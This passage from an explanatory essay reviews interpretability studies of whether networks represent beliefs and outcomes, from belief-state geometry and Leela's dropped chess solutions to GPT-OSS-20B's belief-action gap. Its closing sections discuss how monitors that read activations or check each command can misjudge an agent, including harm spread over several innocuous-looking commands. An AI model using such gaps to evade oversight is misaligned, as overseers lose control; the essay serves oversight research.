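It would help to compare the activations with exactly what an ideal observer should believe at each moment. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using small transformers that predict sequences of symbols. Each sequence was generated by a hidden Markov model, which moves at random among hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. The ideal observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far.

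One of their examples is a machine that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each of the three phases a probability of one third. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that a random digit comes next. After seeing 1 and then 0, two phases are equally likely, and the next digit will be 0 in one and 1 in the other. In both cases the next digit has a 50% chance of being 0, but the digit after that has a 100% chance of being 0 in the first case and a 25% chance in the second. The observer's belief state, meaning its probabilities for the three phases, therefore contains information about later digits that its prediction of the next digit does not.

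Shai and colleagues calculated the correct belief state b for every sequence and used linear regression to predict it from the activations a:

b ≈ Wa + c

For a machine with three hidden states, the correct belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The regression found nearly the same fractal in a two-dimensional subspace of the network's 64 activations. It still worked when fitted on 20% of the sequences and tested on the rest. Shuffling the belief states among the sequences collapsed the pattern to a point.

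They also used a machine with 36 possible belief states, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² of 0.95), but matched the distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² of 0.31). So the network kept distinctions that didn't affect its next prediction. For this machine, the researchers had to combine activations from all layers to recover the belief states.

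The comparison is more demanding than a calibration check because one linear map has to recover many beliefs correctly at once. The map can still rescale and shift the values it reads, as the door probe did with the overconfident agent, so a good fit doesn't prove that the network's own probabilities are numerically correct.

*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) later found such geometry in recurrent networks as well as transformers, and *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) explained how attention could build it. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models that had never trained on these machines. They gave each model 20,000 letters from one of 40 machines. In the last quarter of the text, linear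 probes recovered the correct belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief in the activations with a different one, the model's predictions mostly shifted to match the new one.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) came closer to studying agents by training transformers to predict two simple automata that respond to each other's outputs. The activations contained a separate belief about each automaton, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) had found for machines that don't interact. If each automaton has three hidden states and there are three possible actions, separate beliefs need 10 dimensions, compared with 26 for a joint belief. Replacing the belief about one automaton closed about 98% of the gap between the network's predictions and the correct ones for the new belief, though some other pairs of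 automata were harder to steer this way.

All these networks observe without choosing actions. They represent a belief about the hidden state of something else. That belief determines what they should predict next, but the prediction doesn't require working out what would happen if they acted differently.

### Changing the success rate

A stronger test for an agent would make its experience differ from the true success rate. Suppose an agent learns to open locks, and blue locks open on 70% of attempts. The researcher then lowers the true rate to 30% and probes the agent's activations for the chance that the next attempt will work.

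The result of the simplest version of the test is known in advance. Just after the change, the agent has the same weights and sees the same lock, so its activations are the same as before. A probe trained before the change will still output 70%, and one retrained on the new results will output 30%. The probes would give these answers even if the activations contained only the colour of the lock.

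The test becomes informative if the researcher keeps the old probe fixed while the agent gathers evidence. The agent needs a memory, and its training should include episodes with different rates, or it would have no reason to revise its estimate. Suppose its past experience of blue locks deserves the same weight as seven successes in ten attempts. After s successes in n new attempts, the best estimate is (7 + s) / (10 + n):

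| New attempts | Successes | Best estimate | Fixed probe, if the activations contain only colour | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| 20 | 6 | 43% | 70% | 30% |
| 100 | 30 | 34% | 70% | 30% |

The middle row is the most useful because an agent with a sensible estimate should produce a reading near 43% at that point, which differs from both the old and new rates.

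A probe might still calculate the estimate itself from a record of past successes and failures. Varying the number of attempts makes this harder for a linear probe, because no single weighted sum of the two counts gives the right proportion for every number of attempts. The researcher could also use Nayebi's lotteries with known odds to infer a probability from the agent's choices, then compare it with the probe's output.

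A search found no study that runs this whole test, but parts of it have been done. Balcells and colleagues recorded models' activations on text generated by a machine at one setting, then trained probes to predict the beliefs that would be correct at another setting. The probes did better when the two settings were similar, so the activations reflect the particular process that generated the text. They also did better than the similarity of the beliefs could explain, which suggests that some of the information was not specific to that process. However, the researchers trained a new probe for each combination of settings, whereas the changed-rate test needs a fixed probe, and their models weren't taking actions.

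The closest study of agents is *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020). In its bandit tasks, a recurrent agent chooses between two arms for 20 steps. In some of these tasks, each arm gives a reward with a probability that is fixed within an episode but differs between episodes, so the agent has to learn the probabilities as it goes. The ideal agent counts each arm's successes and failures. It needs both counts because an arm with one success in two tries has the same estimated rate as an arm with ten in twenty, but the agent would learn more from trying the first arm again.

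The trained agents earned almost exactly as much as the ideal one. Mikulik and colleagues trained networks to translate the agent's memory into the ideal agent's counts and back, and the translations were fairly accurate. But translation between these states often worked about as well for untrained agents, because a recurrent network with random weights keeps a trace of its recent inputs, and a translator with three hidden layers can compute the counts from that trace. The study is therefore better evidence that the agents behaved as if they tracked the rates than that their activations contained a readable estimate. Mikulik and colleagues also didn't apply a fixed probe after a change of rate.

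*Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (Hayes, 2026) probes agents directly for future events. The agents search a small grid for food and avoid threats, guided by noisy cues. Probes on their internal activity predicted events in the next five steps only weakly, with an AUC of 0.60 for reaching food, 0.65 for eating it and 0.58 for hitting a threat. Internal activity early in an episode predicted success over the whole episode with an average AUC of 0.76, but the agents' observations alone gave the same average. A decaying record of recent cues, which Hayes had built into the agents' input, reached 0.84.

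AUC doesn't measure calibration, so these figures don't show whether the probes' probabilities matched how often the events occurred. It is also unclear how predictable the events were. If they depended mostly on chance or on the agent's own random choices, even a perfect estimate in the activations might have scored little better.

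## Does an agent act on the outcomes it represents?

An agent's activations may contain an accurate prediction that doesn't affect what the agent does. The household games gave some evidence of this, since probes did equally well on two policies with very different success rates, but only after each policy had chosen its command. In Leela, researchers can trace the choice of a move through the layers as the network computes it.

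### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

Leela's policy head, the network's output stage, turns the last layer's activations into move probabilities. The logit lens applies such an output stage to the activations of an earlier layer. Sandmann and colleagues adapted it to Leela by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero and keeping only the steps that rescale the activations. This gives the move the network would choose if the later layers added nothing. The method has no weights to train, so it can't learn chess from labels as a large probe might.

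Leela's layers are numbered 0 to 14. In a tournament between the layers, playing the lens's top moves gave a rating of 1,356 at layer 12 and 1,670 at layer 13, compared with 2,268 for the full network.

A forgotten puzzle is one whose correct first move has the highest probability at some earlier layer but not in the output. Sandmann and colleagues searched about 900,000 Lichess puzzles with much the same filter as Jenner's team. They also required Leela to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves, given the moves before it. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that passed the filter and that Leela solves.

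In one forgotten puzzle, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and force mate on the next move. Leela instead plays the queen to c8, a quiet move that leaves Black losing:

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 | 45.7% | 47.9% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Three losing queen captures | 52.3% | 43.9% | 5.9% | 16.1% | 0.6% |
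| Queen to c8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

### Is look-ahead the source of the dropped solutions?

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead computes the correct solution and that a learned preference for cautious chess then overrides it. They argue that look-ahead can't be what fails, because it works normally in forgotten puzzles, and that weakening the preference for caution brings the solutions back.

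The researchers repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles to show that look-ahead works. Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect, and so did zeroing the attention weight in head L12H12 that links that square to the first move's target square. Both effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The researchers gave these probes the correct first move, which Leela does not play. The probes therefore predicted how play would continue after a rejected move, but only the player's own later move.

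However, look-ahead can be active in a position without being the reason a middle layer ranks the right move first. In the example, the right move already ranks first after layer 0, where four queen captures share 98% of the probability. That looks like a general bias towards queen captures. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a layer that simply gives such moves high probability will sometimes rank the right one first. By layer 12 of the example, the losing captures have lost most of their probability, which is harder to explain by such a bias.

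A more direct test is to cut the link and see whether the solution is still the top move. Sandmann and colleagues did this for the 3,781 forgotten puzzles in which the solution was still the top move at layer 13. When they cut the links in L12H12 and one other head, the solution lost the top rank in 32.2% of these puzzles, compared with 8.4% when they cut each head's strongest other link. That is about 1,200 puzzles, or 14% of all the forgotten ones. The experiment therefore establishes that the solution depended on look-ahead in a minority of the forgotten puzzles, but the true share may be much higher, because information about later moves can also travel by other routes.

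The value head can recognise a winning position when the network receives it as input, but this doesn't show that the network predicted that position when choosing a move. The researchers played the right move and Leela's choice, then ran the network on the resulting positions. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gave a higher chance of winning after the right move than after Leela's choice. At the puzzle position itself, it gave an average win probability of only 21.6%, which rose to 75.6% after the right move. In the queen example, the probability rose from 1.4% to 99.8%.

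The low value at the start is also close to a correct forecast of Leela's own play, because Leela probably won't find the winning move. Sandmann and colleagues averaged the win probabilities after every legal move, weighted by how likely Leela was to play each one, and got 23.0%.

### Steering against caution

For the last part of the argument, Sandmann and colleagues needed a measure of caution. They used the scoring rules in an old version of Stockfish, which rate such things as king safety and the opponent's threats. For a score c, the network's preference in position s is

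Δc = Σ π(m) × [c(s after m) − c(s)]

where π(m) is the probability of move m. The sum is the average change in the score that the network's next move would bring. In the late layers, this preference shifted toward protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then calculated which direction in the activations would increase the preference for reducing threats, and subtracted it at layer 13. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the setting. Random directions had much smaller effects.

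Steering also solved puzzles that the network had not solved at any layer. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same setting solved 519 that Leela had failed and failed 129 that Leela had solved. It solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in that set and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These figures imply that roughly 240 of the 519 were in the second group. Puzzles reward aggressive play, so making the network bolder will solve some of them whether or not it had already found the answer. We would expect the higher rate for forgotten puzzles if caution were suppressing solutions, but not all of the 71.7% can count as evidence of that.

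Leela's training targets probably don't explain why it rejects these moves. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces those targets, and it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move, so training would have favoured the solution had these positions come up. The last layer's caution is probably a good general rule that fails in unusual positions, since that layer improves Leela's play overall.

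There is good evidence that Leela can represent a winning line, and even use it in computing its move probabilities, without playing it. In some of the 8,648 puzzles, Leela probably finds the solution through look-ahead but a preference for cautious moves outweighs it. The experiments don't establish how many puzzles fit this account.

### The belief-action gap

Language-model agents write out their reasoning, so researchers have more places to look for a mismatch between information and action. Okcu and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B in a fully visible nine-by-nine grid where the agent has to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. They recorded 3,194 decisions and compared the action the model chose after reasoning with the one it gave when they forced it to answer immediately.

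Their measure needs a belief and a set of values. The belief q gives a probability to each possible state, and comes from probes for the agent's position, the key and the door. The values g come from inverse reinforcement learning, which works backward from an agent's choices to the values that would best explain them. If the agent takes action a, the belief-action gap is

R = max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

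E is the average over states s, weighted by the belief q, and T gives the next state. The gap is the expected value the agent gives up by not taking the best action under its decoded belief.

In the paper's invented example, the agent's belief about its position is spread over nine squares. Moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up has 3.95, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48. If the agent knew which square it was on, it could choose the best move for that square, and its expected value would be 5.34. The increase of 1.39 over moving up is the value of knowing the state. The gap excludes it because the agent can't be inconsistent with information it lacks.

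| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the agent's actions fit its decoded beliefs better, even though those beliefs are less precise. The position probe's top prediction was within one square of the true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after. The model may still have accurate information about its position, because the probes read only the last three tokens and the model can still attend to the grid in its prompt.

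The fall in the gap is hard to interpret because Okcu and colleagues fitted separate values before and after reasoning. These values predicted 29.2% of the actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing. Fitting the values makes the chosen actions look as good as possible, so a better fit tends to shrink the gap by itself. Even after reasoning, the fitted values mispredict more than half of the actions, so part of the remaining gap may reflect poor estimates of what the agent values.

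The formula also uses the grid's true rules to determine the next state, so an agent that knows its position but wrongly predicts where a move leads would have a large gap, just like one that predicts correctly but ignores the prediction.

### Choosing a blocked direction

Three decisions show a mismatch without relying on inferred values. In each, the model chose to move into a blocked square, but when Okcu and colleagues asked it about the same grid in a separate run, it correctly answered that this direction was blocked. However, the question may have prompted the model to work out something it had not considered when choosing. Three cases also don't show how often this happens.

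A larger comparison gave a similar result. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points, asked it six questions about the current state and recorded which action it then preferred. The preferred action changed 682 times, but any of the six answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best action to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. Most changes in preference therefore had a cause other than a new mistake about the walls, the key or the door.

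Changing the model's written reasoning often changed its move. After a sentence was added stating that its second choice was the correct move, the model switched to that move in every case where it had given its first choice less than 70% probability, and in 62.5% of cases where it had given its first choice at least 95%. A similar sentence that named no action changed the model's preference in only 9.6% of cases.

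Editing activations had much less effect on the action. Adding a direction associated with a chosen action to the activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with ones from another decision produced the other decision's action in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. The rest of the reasoning, which typically ran to hundreds or thousands of tokens, may have outweighed the edits because the model could still attend to it.

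Okcu and colleagues contrast this weak control with how much they could decode at the same tokens. But they decoded only how firmly the model had settled on an action, not which action it preferred or what that action would do. The experiment gives reason for caution about steering, but it doesn't show an agent ignoring a predicted outcome.

### Similar mismatches in other tasks

Language models also give wrong answers when the right ones can be read from their activations. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) found that a linear probe could read the correct count of repeated tokens at every layer of models that wrote the wrong number. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the wrong number did not settle as the top prediction until about 86% of the way through the network, a late change like Leela's.

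In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), an edit to Llama-3.1-8B restored the first token of the right answer in 84.6% of failures but the complete answer in only 38.0%. Restoring a correct first token is therefore weak evidence that a model had the whole answer.

Some of the reported gaps are larger than the evidence supports. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on physician-written medical cases. A probe separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.982, while the model's written answers flagged 45.1% of the hazards. The paper reports a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two figures measure different things. A model could rank the cases perfectly, for an AUC of 1, and still flag fewer than half of the hazards if its threshold for flagging a case is high.

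*PaperGuide* (2026) compared a model's reasoning with its choice among three options. When Qwen2.5-7B correctly identified the best option, it chose that option 41.6% of the time, and further training raised this to 50.3%. Random choice would have picked it a third of the time, so the reasoning had little influence on the choice.

### How long a written plan lasts

An agent may also write down what it intends to do and then drift away from it. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, measured how much a plan affects later activations in the same household games that Guo and colleagues used. They had Llama-3.1-70B write a step-by-step plan before its second action, then continue the game. Afterwards they replayed the same actions and observations with the request and the plan removed. Just before each action, they compared the activations from the two versions:

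contrast = 1 − cos(h with plan, h without plan)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of activations point in the same direction, so a contrast of zero means the plan does not change that direction.

Across 80 tasks, the average contrast fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

This doesn't show that the model forgot the plan. The replayed history includes thoughts and actions the model wrote while following the plan, so even the version without it soon contains some of the same information. The two histories also differ in length and layout, which matters most just after the plan appears. A small overall contrast could still determine the next command, because the cosine measures the change across all activations, not just the part that affects the choice. In an exploratory test of Qwen3 on 15 tasks,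 the contrast instead grew over time, to about 0.13.

Mehta and Datta also tested what happens when an agent loses its older messages. Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history and in 22.0% when it kept only the instructions and the four latest messages. Keeping the plan as well did not help, and the agent succeeded in 20.7% of runs. It evidently needed other parts of the history, such as what it had already seen and done.

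An agent's plan at the start of a task is a limited guide to its later behaviour, because its later actions may depend more on what has happened since than on what it originally intended.

### Forecasting the outcome and forecasting the agent

An agent may not act on the outcome a probe decodes, even when that prediction is correct. Suppose an agent can choose between two commands, one of which would break a program, and a probe identifies the harmful one 98% of the time. The agent chooses the harmless command 80% of the time. An overseer who expects it to choose the command the probe marks as harmless will be right about 79% of the time, if the probe's errors are unrelated to the agent's choices (0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2). A perfect probe would raise this only to 80%.

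Evidence that an agent represents a harm is therefore no reason to expect the agent to avoid it. It is also no reason to expect the harm to happen, because the agent may be representing the result of an action it is about to reject.

A monitor that checks each written command before it runs, as one could in the household games, does not need to forecast the agent's choice. But an agent can also do damage through a series of commands that each look harmless, and stopping that in advance requires forecasting its later choices.

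Reading the choice directly from the activations can also mislead an overseer. At layer 12 of the queen example, an overseer using the logit lens would have expected the capture on f1 with 88% confidence. In written reasoning, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found that from layer 20 on, a probe could identify the answer a model was about to mention next with over 90% accuracy, but could identify the model's final answer only about 20% of the time. An overseer could easily mistake an option the model is only discussing for its decision.

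An agent's actions also depend on the software around its network. By definition, Leela's network alone plays the wrong first move in every forgotten puzzle. Sandmann and colleagues found that the full chess engine plays the right move in 53.7% of these puzzles when it searches up to eight positions, and in 99.1% when it searches up to 2,048. The network's activations for the starting position are the same in each case, so an overseer can't use them to predict the engine's move without also knowing how much it will search.
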